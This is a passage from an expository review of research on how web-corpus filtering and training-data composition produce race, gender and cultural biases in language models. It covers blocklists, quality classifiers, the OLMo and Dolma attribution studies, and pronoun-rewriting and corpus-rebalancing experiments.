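Developers discard most of the web pages they collect, and their filters change who appears in the corpus. A blocklist, for example, removes any document containing a forbidden word. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that C4's blocklist removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% in White-aligned English. They classified the documents with the same classifier as the later study of African American Language.

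The blocklist also removed a high proportion of documents mentioning sexual orientation. In a small sample of removed documents, 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" and 36% of those mentioning "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. But the blocklist explains little of the scarcity of African American Language. By Deas and colleagues' count, African American Language made up 0.11% of the documents before filtering and 0.07% after.

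Many newer corpora rely on quality classifiers. Developers train a classifier to distinguish reference texts, such as Wikipedia articles, from random web pages, then keep the pages that resemble the reference texts. Such a classifier can select pages for their style rather than their quality. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, found that reformatting documents to look like Wikipedia would reverse about 7% of the FineWeb-Edu classifier's decisions. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) describes a classifier that favored short texts because its reference texts were short.

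Deas and colleagues tested 16 language, toxicity and quality filters, and 13 scored African American Language lower than the English typical of White Americans. But they selected texts that the dialect classifier rated at least 80% likely to be in the dialect, and in C4, annotators found features of African American Language in less than a third of the texts that met this threshold. Many filters may therefore have been rejecting lists of search terms, as they are supposed to, rather than the dialect.

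Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, provide the only filter study here that counts combined identities. They looked for people with Wikipedia pages in samples of Common Crawl from August 2024 and classified them by gender and origin. "Post-colonial" includes people from former colonies and minorities such as African Americans. The last three columns show the share of mentions that each filter removes:

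| Group | Share of mentions | C4's blocklist | Filter based on Wikipedia | Filter based on pages shared on Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Western men | 66.6% | 2.3% | 15.1% | 44.6% |
| Western women | 17.3% | 4.2% | 12.7% | 33.1% |
| Post-colonial men | 11.9% | 1.6% | 17.2% | 42.6% |
| Post-colonial women | 4.1% | 3.0% | 11.2% | 33.4% |

Post-colonial women are the smallest group, but multiplying the separate shares of women and post-colonial people predicts a share of only 3.4%. The low shares of women and of post-colonial people therefore explain why post-colonial women are so rare, without any additional underrepresentation specific to the combination.

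Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harmful text increase the underrepresentation of women. C4's blocklist does lower women's share of mentions, but only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The real effect on C4 was probably larger, because the study removed only the offending sentences, while C4 dropped whole documents. The Reddit-based quality filter has a larger, opposite effect, raising women's share to 24.7%. The researchers give this result less weight because quality filters are poor at removing toxic text, but a filter's purpose is irrelevant to its effect on the make-up of a corpus.

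Among Western women, the harm filters removed pornographic actor more often than any other occupation, although it is not among the most common occupations in the unfiltered text. Removing such mentions may reduce one stereotype about women but also make women slightly rarer in the text overall.

### Whether models use these patterns

A corpus contains far more patterns than researchers can count, and a model may not rely on the ones they choose to count. In a second experiment, Guo and Caliskan tested how strongly four early language models associated Mexican American women's names, as opposed to White men's, with the emergent stereotypes from the survey. The association was 1.51 standard deviations in ELMo, 0.86 in BERT and 0.16 in GPT, and it was reversed in GPT-2, at −0.32. These models differ in both training text and design. The researchers could not afford to train them all on the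 same text, so they could not tell which of the two caused the differences.

Dodge and colleagues compared the sentiment of text about two ethnic groups in C4. In paragraphs that mention "Jewish", 73.2% of the emotionally charged words were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in *New York Times* articles and absent in Al Jazeera articles, so the statistics depend on the source. The researchers noted that they had not shown a causal link between these statistics and bias in a model.

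None of these studies counted how often Latina characters struggle in fiction like the tutoring stories. Outsiders cannot do this for the exact corpora behind GPT-4 and Claude, which are not public. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports, and the reports on these two models were among those that did not mention how the developers had filtered harmful text from the training data.

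## Studies that compare a model's output with its source text

A few open models have public training corpora, which researchers can search for the things the models write about. The most detailed comparison of a model's output with its corpus uses OLMo-7B, whose developers published its corpus, Dolma.

### Tracing food and clothing back to the corpus

In *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, Li, Goel and colleagues (2024) gave OLMo-7B openings such as "My neighbor is Japanese. At dinner, she probably likes to eat" for 110 cultures, nearly all of them nationalities. They used similar openings about what the neighbor was wearing. The model wrote 300 completions per culture for each topic, 100 each with "he", "she" and "my neighbor". The completions included 2,370 different foods and 1,002 different garments.

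For each item, the researchers searched Dolma for documents that link it to the culture. They first calculated how much a document is about that culture:

signal = log₂(mentions of the culture ÷ mentions of all other cultures)

If the signal is 0 or more, the document counts as long as the culture and the item appear within 2,048 tokens of each other, the most text that OLMo-7B processes at once. If it is between −1 and 0, they must be at most two sentences apart. For example, a document that mentions Japan six times and other cultures three times has a signal of 1. One that mentions Japan once and other cultures four times has a signal of −2 and doesn't count.

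The next step is a contribution score:

contribution score = documents linking the item to the culture ÷ all documents containing the item

For each item, Li and colleagues compared the scores of all the cultures for which the model had named it. They call an item memorized for a culture if that culture's score is at least 2.6 standard deviations above the average. Biryani meets this threshold for India, while roast turkey doesn't meet it for any culture. If the model named an item for five cultures or fewer, they instead call it memorized for the culture with the highest score, provided that score is above 1/110.

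Under this rule, an item that the model names for six or seven cultures can never qualify, however closely Dolma links it to one of them, because none of *n* values can be more than √(*n* − 1) standard deviations above their average, which is 2.45 for seven values. The rule also makes it hard for cultures to share an item. It counts "hijab" as memorized for Iran but not for Saudi Arabia, so a hijab worn by a Saudi neighbor counts as a borrowing from Iran. Even so, the results agreed fairly well, especially for clothing, with the judgments of 257 people from eight of the cultures about which items were typical of their own.

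### How much frequency explains

Cultures that appeared in more documents had more memorized items, with a rank correlation of 0.67 for food and 0.54 for clothing. The model had at least one memorized food for 97 of the 110 cultures, but at least one memorized garment for only 45.

Part of this correlation comes from how the score is calculated, which gives frequently mentioned cultures an advantage for almost any item, even one more typical of somewhere else. Suppose a soup appears in 10,000 documents, of which 2,000 link it to France and 200 to Andorra. France scores 0.2 and Andorra 0.02. But if Dolma has a million documents about France and only a thousand about Andorra, the soup is in 20% of the Andorran documents and 0.2% of the French ones.

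In a check on a newer version of OLMo, the correlation for food was even higher, at 0.83, but the check covered only ten cultures. These were chosen from the cultures with the most and the fewest different items, and selecting from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation.

The study has an advantage over most audits because it used a version of OLMo-7B with no post-training, so human raters could not have caused the patterns in its completions.

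### Why everyone wears a shirt

Most completions contained nothing specific to the culture:

| Kind of item | Examples | Share of food answers | Share of clothing answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named for at least half of the cultures | Chicken, rice, jeans, shirt | 79.2% | 91.1% |
| Memorized for this culture | Miso soup for Japan | 4.1% | 0.8% |
| Memorized for another culture | Kimono for South Korea | 11% | 4% |
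| Loosely based on another item | Grilled chicken, gown | 4.9% | 3.1% |

Only 98 foods, about 4% of the different foods, are generic, but the model named them repeatedly. Generic items are extremely common in Dolma, where nearly all the generic garments appear, on average, at least 1,000 times as often as the memorized ones. The more often a generic item appears in Dolma, the more cultures the model named it for, with correlations of 0.55 for clothing and 0.52 for food.

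Overall frequency should not matter by itself, because training rewards a model for matching what follows particular words. But Dolma probably contains very little about what a Yemeni neighbor is wearing, and the model had no memorized garments for Yemen. With so few examples, it seems to use what usually follows "is probably wearing".

Li and colleagues call memorized items "highly desirable" and generic ones undesirable. This is debatable, since a Japanese neighbor is much more likely to be wearing a shirt than a kimono. Because of reporting bias, a model that mentioned kimonos more often could match the text about Japan more closely while describing life there less accurately.

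The United States is one of the most frequent cultures in Dolma, yet nearly 96% of the clothing answers for it were generic and only 3% were memorized. Jeans and shirts are ordinary American clothes, but a method based on distinctive items can't identify them as American. The researchers also pooled the answers for "he" and "she", so their results don't show whether the model's answers for, say, Iranian women differ from what its answers for Iranians and for women separately would predict.

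### Age and gender, online and in résumés

Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan (2025), in *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models*, examined whether online media and language models portray women as younger than men. Their study comes closest to comparing a combination of identities in both a model's output and its source text.

One study began with nearly 1.4 million images and videos. Human coders judged the women in Google's image results for 3,434 social roles, such as "doctor" and "neighbor", to be younger than the men. The researchers also compared photographs of celebrities, whose ages did not have to be estimated because their birth dates were known. The women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men on the film site IMDb, 5.4 years younger in Google Images and 3.3 years younger on Wikipedia. The US census shows no systematic age difference between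 men and women in the workforce.

For text, the researchers used embeddings instead of counting ages on web pages. Their main results come from GPT-2 Large, which OpenAI trained mostly on pages linked from Reddit. They placed 3,495 roles on one scale from female to male and another from young to old, and the positions on the two scales correlated at 0.87. Eight other models, including GloVe and GPT-4, showed a similar pattern.

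That correlation compares roles with one another. For example, "intern" is near the young and female end, and "chairman of the board" is near the old and male end. The text could link senior jobs with men and junior jobs with women even if it portrayed men and women in the same job as the same age.

In June 2024, the researchers tested for the age gap within occupations by having ChatGPT, running GPT-4o mini, write 34,560 résumés for 54 occupations. They used 32 names, chosen so that the male and female names were similar in popularity, ethnicity and perceived age. Within the same occupation, applicants with women's names were on average 1.6 years younger and had 0.9 years less experience than those with men's names. In a smaller set, ChatGPT chose the name and gender itself, and the women were on average 1.3 years younger. This second result is more relevant to stories, because the model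 invented both the gender and the age.

The images, the text and the résumés therefore all associate women with youth, but the main article doesn't report whether the occupations with the largest age gaps online also have the largest gaps in the résumés. Such a match would be much stronger evidence of a link. It is also unclear how much the 1.6-year gap differs from the real one, because the census figures that split age by gender cover five broad industries instead of single occupations, and women may in fact be younger in jobs they have entered recently.

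ChatGPT also scored the résumés from 1 to 100, which allowed a proper test for an interaction between age and gender. Older applicants scored higher, and each extra year of age was associated with a 0.04-point larger increase for men than for women, a difference of one point over 25 years. Among young applicants, however, women scored higher than men.

### Asking a question and asking for a script

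A model may also use different patterns for different kinds of request. Kazemi, Popli and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male*, surveyed 695 people in India, Kenya, Nigeria and the United States about who usually does each of 22 jobs and household tasks. Only 30 of them were American. The researchers put the same questions to eight models, then asked them for media content, such as a script for a short video about "an Indian person" working as a doctor.

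When asked directly, the five general-purpose models gave answers that mostly matched local opinion (average correlation 0.81). Those answers implied that men do 44% of the roles on average, but men were 66% of the protagonists in the scripts the models wrote. In published analyses of film and television, the male share is about 75%. Kazemi and colleagues conclude that the scripts reflect media in the training corpora.

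The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the researchers converted answers such as "most often men" to 75% male and counted a script with no clear protagonist as half male. A more serious problem is that the scripts in English show almost no skew:

| Language of the prompt | Male share in scripts |
|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.4% |
| Yoruba | 71.9% |
| Swahili | 62.4% |
| English | 51.3% |
| Hausa | 50.3% |

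The 66% apparently leaves out the English scripts. The four local languages average 67%, and including English for all four nationalities would lower that to about 59%. The sample for the main result is also exactly 22,000 responses smaller than the full sample, which matches the number of English scripts the design produces. Yet in US film and television, 80.5% of working characters are male. If the model simply drew on existing scripts when asked to write one, its English output should skew male too. Post-training may have reduced the skew more in English than in other languages, but the study doesn't test this.

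Prompt wording could explain some of the differences between languages. The published Hindi example uses a masculine noun for "person" and masculine verb forms. The Hausa example uses the plural "some Nigerians", which makes a single protagonist less likely. Yoruba has no grammatical gender, so its 71.9% is better evidence of a male default.

The match with film also breaks down for some individual roles. These are male shares, with the models' figures converted from the study's average scores:

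| Role | Models, when asked | Models' scripts | Feature films in several countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 70% | 58% | 84% |
| Legislator | 86% | 67% | 91% |
| University teacher | 54% | 61% | 94% |

Doctors and legislators were male less often in the scripts than in the direct answers, a shift away from the pattern in film. Most of the shift toward men came from domestic and service roles. The largest shift was for cooks, but the Yoruba translation confused "cook" with "police officer".

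The study shows that the format of a request can change whom a model portrays. A question about who usually does a job resembles factual writing about work, while a request for a script resembles fiction, and the two kinds of text may have different gender patterns. The models could describe local opinion when asked, but telling them to match the real demographics of a role did not reliably bring their scripts closer to that opinion, so their factual knowledge evidently has limited influence on the characters they write.

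The researchers did not examine any training corpus, so they can only guess which texts are responsible. Their best evidence comes from UlizaLlama3, a Swahili model whose developers trained it further on conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. It was the only model whose scripts had more women than its direct answers implied. This is consistent with an influence of training text, but the evidence is weak because it comes from one model with a borderline result (p = 0.05).

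Generated stories also differ from human fiction in ways unrelated to identity. *CASPER in the Machine* (2026) reports that characters in generated stories are more stylized and more likely to reach a definite conclusion. So even an open model's stories are not a simple sample of the fiction in its corpus.

### The same opening words in corpora and models

Model output is easier to compare with its source text when both are single sentences. In *Generative Language Models Exhibit Social Identity Biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) had 56 models complete sentences that began with "We are" or "They are", then collected human sentences with the same openings from four pretraining corpora. In the corpora, the odds of a positive sentence were 1.68 times as high after "We are" as after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 1.69 times as high after "They are". For the models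 without post-training, the pooled estimates were higher, at 1.93 and 2.15.

Compared individually with the human text, 44 models showed no significant difference in favoring "we", and 42 showed none in hostility to "they". A nonsignificant difference can still be large if the estimates are imprecise. Models trained to follow instructions were less hostile to "they" than comparable models without that training, so post-training seems to weaken a pattern that is also in the corpora. The sentences don't specify who "we" and "they" are, so the results don't extend to particular groups.

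### When the counts and the output disagree

A medical study was less successful at matching a model's output to text. In *Seeds of Stereotypes*, Hansen, Andersen and colleagues (2024) searched 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, books and other text for mentions of 18 diseases and counted the words for race or gender within 50 words of each mention. They compared these counts with real US disease rates and with the patients GPT-4 had invented in an earlier study.

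In the source text, 45.7% of the racial terms near disease names were counted as references to Black people, who make up about 12% of the US population. Some of these terms probably referred to the color black, and writers often leave a white patient's race unstated. For several diseases, including lupus and HIV, GPT-4 overrepresented Black patients much more than the source text did. For tuberculosis, the source text underrepresented Hispanic people, but GPT-4 overrepresented them.

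The tuberculosis result shows that GPT-4 didn't simply copy these counts, but the corpus could still be the source. Hansen and colleagues suggest that a model could link a group to poverty and poverty to an illness, even if the group and the illness don't often appear together. The relevant text could also be a small part of the corpus, such as teaching cases for medical students. Only about 8% of the disease mentions had a racial term nearby, and GPT-4's training corpus may differ from the public one the researchers searched.

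### Why a match does not identify the cause

Even when a model's output closely matches its source text, the match could come from post-training, especially if the people who rate answers share the associations found on web pages.

Guilbeault and colleagues' experiment with 459 Americans shows that people associate women with youth. Participants who hadn't searched for images of occupations guessed that workers were 2.15 years younger in jobs they considered mostly female. Others found a picture of someone in each job on Google, and those who chose a woman estimated the average age of workers in that job to be 5.46 years lower than those who chose a man did. Online media can therefore influence the beliefs of people who later write web pages or rate a model's answers, so training text and human feedback are not independent sources of bias.

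A comparison is more informative when it rules out a possible source of the bias, as the OLMo-7B study does for human raters. Similarly, if the workforce has no age gap like the one in the résumés, it is hard to explain the résumés' gap as a copy of the workforce. A match between GPT-4o mini's output and public text can't show whether a bias came from pretraining or feedback, because the model went through post-training and its corpus is closed.

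None of these studies compares race and gender together in both the model's output and its source text. Hansen and colleagues counted them separately, and Kazemi and colleagues measured only gender in the scripts, though they varied nationality. For Maria, the comparison would need the share of white boys, white girls, Latino boys and Latina girls who struggle, both in an open model's stories and in similar texts from its corpus. Researchers could then calculate the interaction between race and gender in the stories and in the texts. If it were large in the texts but absent from the stories, the model would probably have learned about girls and about Latinos separately, and nothing specific to Latinas.

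## Studies that follow or change a model's training

A skew in a finished model could come from any stage of its training. For a few open models, developers have published checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Researchers can use them to see when a bias appears. They can also repeat part of the training from a checkpoint with different text to see what difference the text makes.

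### Bias scores rise early

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in more than 780 checkpoints, mostly from two families of open models, OLMo 2 and Pythia. They mainly used two collections of sentence pairs, a revised version of CrowS-Pairs (1,677 pairs) and StereoSet (2,106 pairs). For example, one pair in the revised CrowS-Pairs consists of "Old people can't learn new tricks" and the same sentence about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, adjusted for length. A score above 50% counts as stereotyped.

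These are the CrowS-Pairs scores for OLMo 2 1B, a small model with about a billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts):

| Point in training | Bias score |
|---|---|
| Before any training | 46.1% |
| 0.5% of pretraining | 54.9% |
| 6.8% of pretraining | 58.1% |
| End of pretraining | 59.7% |
| After mid-training, a short stage on selected text | 59.8% |
| After training on example answers | 59.1% |
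| After preference training | 59.9% |
| Finished assistant | 59.7% |

Nearly two-thirds of the rise happened in the first 0.5% of pretraining, and the later stages barely moved the score.

Changes in these scores are more informative than their levels, though, because 50% is a poor zero point. Before training, when the model had no learned associations with religion, it chose the stereotyped sentence in only 21% of the religion pairs. The format of the test must have produced that score, perhaps because some group names split into more tokens than others. By the end of pretraining the religion score was 43%, still nominally anti-stereotyped, even though training had moved it 22 points towards the stereotypes.

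Bias and language ability grew together in OLMo 2 1B. Across its checkpoints, the CrowS-Pairs score correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with a measure of how well the model predicts the last word of a passage. This is weak evidence of a link, because any two quantities that rise during training will correlate. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) provides more specific evidence about timing. Its Pythia models learned grammatical gender agreement between steps 100 and 1,000 of 143,000, and at about the same point they suddenly began to prefer male words strongly.

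### Does the corpus predict which stereotypes a model prefers?

Yahia and colleagues then checked whether the models' preferences follow the corpus. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often two words appear together with how often they would if they were independent:

PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [P(*u*, *v*) ÷ (P(*u*) × P(*v*))]

With counts from a sample of *M* words, this becomes

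PMI(*u*, *v*) = log₂ [*c*(*u*, *v*) × *M* ÷ (*c*(*u*) × *c*(*v*))]

where *c*(*u*) and *c*(*v*) count each word, and *c*(*u*, *v*) counts the times that *u* has *v* within 40 words on either side. (The researchers also add 1 to each count, to avoid taking the logarithm of zero.)

One of their example pairs describes Italy as full of either lazy or diligent people. Suppose a sample of a billion words contains "Italy" 100,000 times, "lazy" 20,000 times and "diligent" 5,000 times, and that "Italy" has "lazy" nearby 320 times and "diligent" nearby 20 times. The PMI is log₂ 160, or 7.3, for "lazy" and log₂ 40, or 5.3, for "diligent". The difference of 2 means "lazy" is four times (2²) as closely tied to "Italy". The raw counts differ by a factor of 16, but PMI corrects for "lazy" being four times as common in the sample.

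The formula does not correct for the width of the window. Two words can co-occur in 80 positions, so unrelated words score about 6.3 instead of 0. The researchers used only the difference between the two PMIs, which cancels this constant.

They compared this difference with the model's choice for every sentence pair, using a partial rank correlation that controlled for word frequency and sentence length. The correlation was absent before training. From step 2,000 (about 4 billion tokens), it was positive and statistically significant for both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B, on both collections of pairs. In OLMo 2, it then stayed fairly stable through the rest of pretraining, mid-training and post-training. It was also positive for most individual types of bias.

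This is better evidence than a match between averages, because the corpus helps predict which stereotypes a model prefers. But Yahia and colleagues show the correlations only in charts. The link could also be indirect, since a model could learn the same stereotype from a web page that calls Italians idle without using the word "lazy". The word counts would then be a sign of what the corpus contains, and removing the counted sentences might change little.

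### Ten runs on the same text

Training also depends on a random seed, which sets the model's initial parameters and the order of the training text. Van der Wal and colleagues trained five sizes of Pythia nine more times each, with new seeds. Yahia and colleagues scored all ten versions of the largest of these five, which has 410 million parameters.

The final CrowS-Pairs scores ranged from 48.8% to 52.8%. The two lowest came from seeds 3 and 4, which van der Wal and colleagues had identified as outliers because their prediction error spiked during training. These two models may have looked least biased because they had learned less. Without them, the range shrinks from 3.9 points to 2.0.

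Scores for individual types of bias varied much more. For physical appearance they ranged from 46% to 65%, which Yahia and colleagues describe as substantial variation that the overall score hides. But this category has only 72 pairs. Choosing at random on each pair would give a standard deviation of about 5.9 points across ten models, and the observed figure was also 5.9. Van der Wal and colleagues likewise attribute the large variance in their bias measures to unreliable benchmarks. Auditors who compare two models on a category this small could easily mistake noise for a difference in bias.

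### Twenty-five corpora

A second set of models varies the text. The DataDecide project trained models of the same design and size on different corpora, or "recipes", with 100 billion tokens each. Yahia and colleagues scored 25 of them. In this selection, each score has a margin of error of a little over two points:

| Training corpus | CrowS-Pairs | StereoSet |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma 1.7 | 56.2% | 61.0% |
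| Dolma 1.7 without Reddit | 56.3% | 60.4% |
| Dolma 1.7 without code | 57.1% | 61.6% |
| Dolma 1.7 without Flan, a set of worked tasks | 55.3% | 61.4% |
| Falcon+CC | 56.1% | 61.7% |
| Falcon+CC, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 59.8% | 63.7% |
| DCLM-Baseline | 59.2% | 61.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the DCLM classifier | 57.3% | 62.9% |
| DCLM-Baseline, top 10% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 55.4% | 60.3% |
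| DCLM-Baseline, top 3% by the FineWeb-Edu classifier | 52.0% | 60.0% |

Removing Reddit from Dolma hardly changed the overall scores, even though Reddit is a likely source of stereotypes. Gender scores moved closer to 50% on both tests, while race scores moved in opposite directions on the two tests. No single source in Dolma seems to be responsible for the bias. Mixing Dolma with DCLM-Baseline in different proportions didn't produce a consistent trend.

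Yahia and colleagues report that the DCLM classifier, a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 in another. They conclude that a filter's effect depends on the corpus. But the drop is small enough to be chance, and the StereoSet scores rose in both corpora, so the reversal is far from certain.

The FineWeb-Edu classifier, which favors educational pages, had a larger effect on DCLM-Baseline. Keeping the top 10% of documents lowered the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.8 points, and keeping the top 3% lowered it by 7.2. The StereoSet score also fell by up to 2 points. This is the clearest sign in the 25 recipes that the choice of training text affects bias scores. But selecting educational pages is not enough to ensure fairness, because the model trained on FineWeb-Edu itself scored 57.2%, and that corpus contains almost no African American Language.

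The CrowS-Pairs scores of the 25 models have a standard deviation of 1.8 points, compared with 0.7 for the eight Pythia runs without spikes. Those runs used a smaller model, and the comparison includes only one run per recipe, but the gap suggests that the choice of corpus affects scores more than chance does. Every corpus still produced a model that preferred stereotypes on both tests.

### Rewriting pronouns during training

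Two recipes can differ in millions of documents, so comparing them can't show which texts made the difference. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) took four models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, back to a checkpoint with 7% of pretraining left. They then repeated the rest with the same text in the same order, changing only masculine pronouns to feminine ones. For the model with 1.4 billion parameters, they also did this over the last 21% of pretraining.

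They tested the models on WinoBias, which has sentences such as "The developer argued with the designer because she did not like the design." In their version, the model chose between pronouns for a given job. All the retrained models chose the stereotyped pronoun less often than before, and the largest went from favoring stereotyped pronouns to favoring the opposite ones. CrowS-Pairs gender scores also fell, while the models' general ability to predict text declined only slightly.

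This was an early demonstration that changing a corpus changes a model's bias, and the causal claim is strong because the training was repeated exactly apart from this change. What the model learned is less clear. After billions of tokens with hardly any "he", it may have come to prefer "she" in general. On a test with equal numbers of male and female stereotypes, a model that always chose "she" would score 50% and look unbiased. A general preference can't explain why the largest model went past 50%, but it could explain much of the change in the smaller models.

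Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025), in *Rewriting History*, ran a more targeted version on the 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models. They selected jobs for which the model showed a bias at an early checkpoint and changed pronouns only in documents that mention those jobs. They changed "he" to "she" for stereotypically male jobs and, in a separate experiment, "she" to "he" for stereotypically female jobs. They also reversed the test by giving the model a sentence with a pronoun and having it choose which job the pronoun referred to. A general preference for "she" would not help the model choose.

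The accuracy gap between stereotyped and anti-stereotyped sentences shrank for both models and both kinds of job. Because even identical runs gave slightly different results, the researchers ran each condition three times and compared it with repeated runs on the original text. The links between jobs and pronouns in these models therefore depend at least partly on which pronouns appear in documents about those jobs.

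An experiment on facts shows that documents pairing two terms are sometimes only part of the reason a model associates them. Nadkarni and colleagues identified facts, such as the capital of France, that a model first got right at a given checkpoint. They then went back to the preceding stretch of training and replaced every document that contained both "Paris" and "France", or the equivalent pair for another fact. The models learned fewer of the facts, but their accuracy stayed 31 to 67 points above that of always guessing the most common answer. Learning stopped completely only when the researchers replaced every document that mentioned either term, up to 44% of the text. Stereotypes may behave similarly, in which case deleting the sentences that pair a group with a trait would weaken the stereotype but leave much of it in place.

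### Rebalancing a whole corpus

These experiments changed only part of pretraining, but changing all of it is feasible for very small models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) trained models on about 100 million words, roughly what a 13-year-old has heard. Each run took about 30 hours of processor time, compared with more than 500 for BERT, which the models resemble.

The control runs are the most useful part of these experiments. In one experiment, the researchers copied every sentence with a gendered word and swapped the gender in the copy, which balanced the corpus but made it 59% longer. The bias score, an average of CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, clearly fell. In the control run, they duplicated the same number of random sentences. The model's language ability suffered as much as in the balanced run, but its bias score fell only a little. This comparison is important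 because less capable models usually score as less biased, so poor learning alone can lower the score. Four runs on the balanced corpus with different seeds gave similar results.

In another experiment, the researchers deleted the 3.4% of sentences that classifiers had marked as toxic or hateful. This reduced bias more than deleting an equal number of harmless sentences did. Having a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely hardly reduced bias. Trhlik and colleagues suggest that the rewriting may have introduced the large model's own biases. A simpler explanation is that a stereotype can survive in polite language, since a rewrite that preserves the meaning also preserves who does what to whom. Deleting the toxic sentences probably also removed many mentions of minority groups, and the comparison with harmless sentences doesn't rule out that this loss caused part of the drop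 in bias.

Udagawa and colleagues removed negative sentences from Common Crawl but lacked the resources to train a model on the result, a step this experiment includes. In a third experiment, Trhlik and colleagues had a model randomly swap references to both race and gender throughout the corpus, which reduced bias more than swapping gender alone. Of the changes described here, this comes closest to an intervention on combined identities, but the averaged score can't show whether it affected Black women differently from Black men, for example.

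These small models fill in missing words instead of writing from left to right, and that difference can affect bias. *Seq vs Seq* (2025) compares models of both kinds trained on the same data. The fill-in models chose gender-neutral pronouns much more often, although both kinds strongly favoured male ones. Part of the difference may come from the test, in which the fill-in models filled a blank while the left-to-right models chose between whole sentences. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a corpus has the same effect on every model trained on it.

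### A model that read only novels

The corpora discussed so far consist largely of web pages, encyclopedia articles and transcripts. In *GPT and Prejudice*, Mahran and Simbeck (2025) instead trained a small model on 37 novels from the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries by ten women, including Jane Austen and George Eliot. The model imitated the style of the novels, but its stories soon became incoherent.

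The researchers examined the model's internal states with sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that break a model's activity into many features, few of them active at once. They labelled 665 short prompts with eleven concepts, such as marriage, wealth and duty, ran them through the model, and noted which features responded to which concepts. Gender, family and marriage formed a stable cluster. The sharpest features responded to men, and a few of these responded to men alone. Most features for either gender were also tied to another concept.

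Mahran and Simbeck attribute this to the novels, and they may be right, since marriage is central to most of them. But they did not compare the model with one trained on other books, and almost any English text links women, marriage and family. Their labels also partly overlap. For example, the prompt "His wife" counts as female, male and marriage, so a feature that responds to it will seem to connect the three. They generated some text to check its style but did not measure bias in it.

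### What post-training leaves in place

In OLMo 2 1B, bias scores barely changed after pretraining. To find out whether the model's internal workings also stayed the same, Yahia and colleagues used activation patching. An activation is the set of numbers that a model computes for one token at one layer, or stage of processing. The test has three steps:

1. In the clean run, the model reads both sentences of a pair, and the researchers record its activations and how strongly it prefers the stereotyped sentence.
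2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the word that names the group, such as "Italy", which weakens the preference.
3. In the patched run, they keep the noise but restore a single activation from the clean run.

The share of the lost preference that returns is

effect = (patched − corrupted) ÷ (clean − corrupted)

For gender stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B before post-training, the preference, measured as the average difference in log-probability per token, was 0.241 in the clean run and 0.145 in the corrupted one. Restoring the group word's activation at the first layer raised it to about 0.212. This recovered 0.067 of the 0.096 drop, an effect of 0.70, so that activation evidently carries much of the information the preference depends on.

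The researchers then patched activations from each pretrained model into its assistant version, and from the assistant into the pretrained model. If post-training had changed how the model represents these groups, the patched activations should have worked badly. In OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2, they worked about as well as the model's own. At the first layer, the effect differed by at most 0.024.

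That figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because post-training hardly changed these models' parameters. The typical cosine similarity between the parameters before and after was at least 0.987, so the first-layer activations would have been nearly identical in any case. The similar results at later layers are stronger evidence. The noise also removed only 40% of the gender preference in OLMo 2. Some of the remaining preference may be unrelated to the group, for instance if the stereotyped word is more common in such sentences.

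Post-training changed the strength of the preferences somewhat:

| Model | Gender | Race | Profession |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | +8% | −3% | +14% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | +2% | −4% | +10% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0% | −2% | −9% |

Only three of these nine changes are statistically clear, and all three are increases: gender and profession in OLMo 2, and profession in Qwen2.5.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, reached a similar conclusion about cognitive biases (systematic errors in reasoning and decisions). They separated the effects of pretraining, finetuning data and chance, and found that pretraining was the main cause. Cognitive biases differ from stereotypes about people, so this result parallels the earlier conclusion more than it confirms it.

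### Does debiasing have to happen in pretraining?

Yahia and colleagues conclude that "effective debiasing requires interventions during pre-training". They found that ordinary post-training left the measured stereotypes in place, but they did not test post-training designed to remove them. Trhlik and colleagues tested such methods on models that had already finished pretraining. Several lowered the bias scores, including further training on text with swapped genders. They also cite research suggesting that such methods often hide a bias from simple tests without removing it. That is a good reason to prefer changing the corpus, but it does not show that nothing else can work.

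The conclusion also seems to conflict with the characters that later assistants invent. Several assistants over-represent women, Hispanic people or Asian people in some roles, and in OLMo 3 the odds of a female character were about three times as high after post-training. Both findings can be true, because sentence pairs don't measure how often a group appears. Suppose that post-training triples the odds of a woman in every job (the starting shares are invented):

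| Job | Women before | Women after | More likely gender, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 20% | 43% | Man |
| Nurse | 80% | 92% | Woman |

A test that records only which gender is more likely for each job would show two stereotypes out of two both times, even though the share of women among engineers in the stories would more than double. The odds ratio between the two jobs also stays at 16. Post-training can therefore change who appears in a story without changing the links between groups and roles, which fits the finding of more women but the same stereotypes.

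The experiments in this section mostly score ready-made sentences about one identity at a time, in models with at most 13 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading assistants. None of them changes a corpus and then counts the characters in the stories a model writes. Short benchmarks have also predicted bias in longer text poorly. Yahia and colleagues did use one test that includes combined identities, the question set BBQ, where 27,120 of the 58,492 questions combine race with gender or class. But the two smaller OLMo 2 models tended to choose the same answer letter regardless of the question, which pulls the bias score towards zero.

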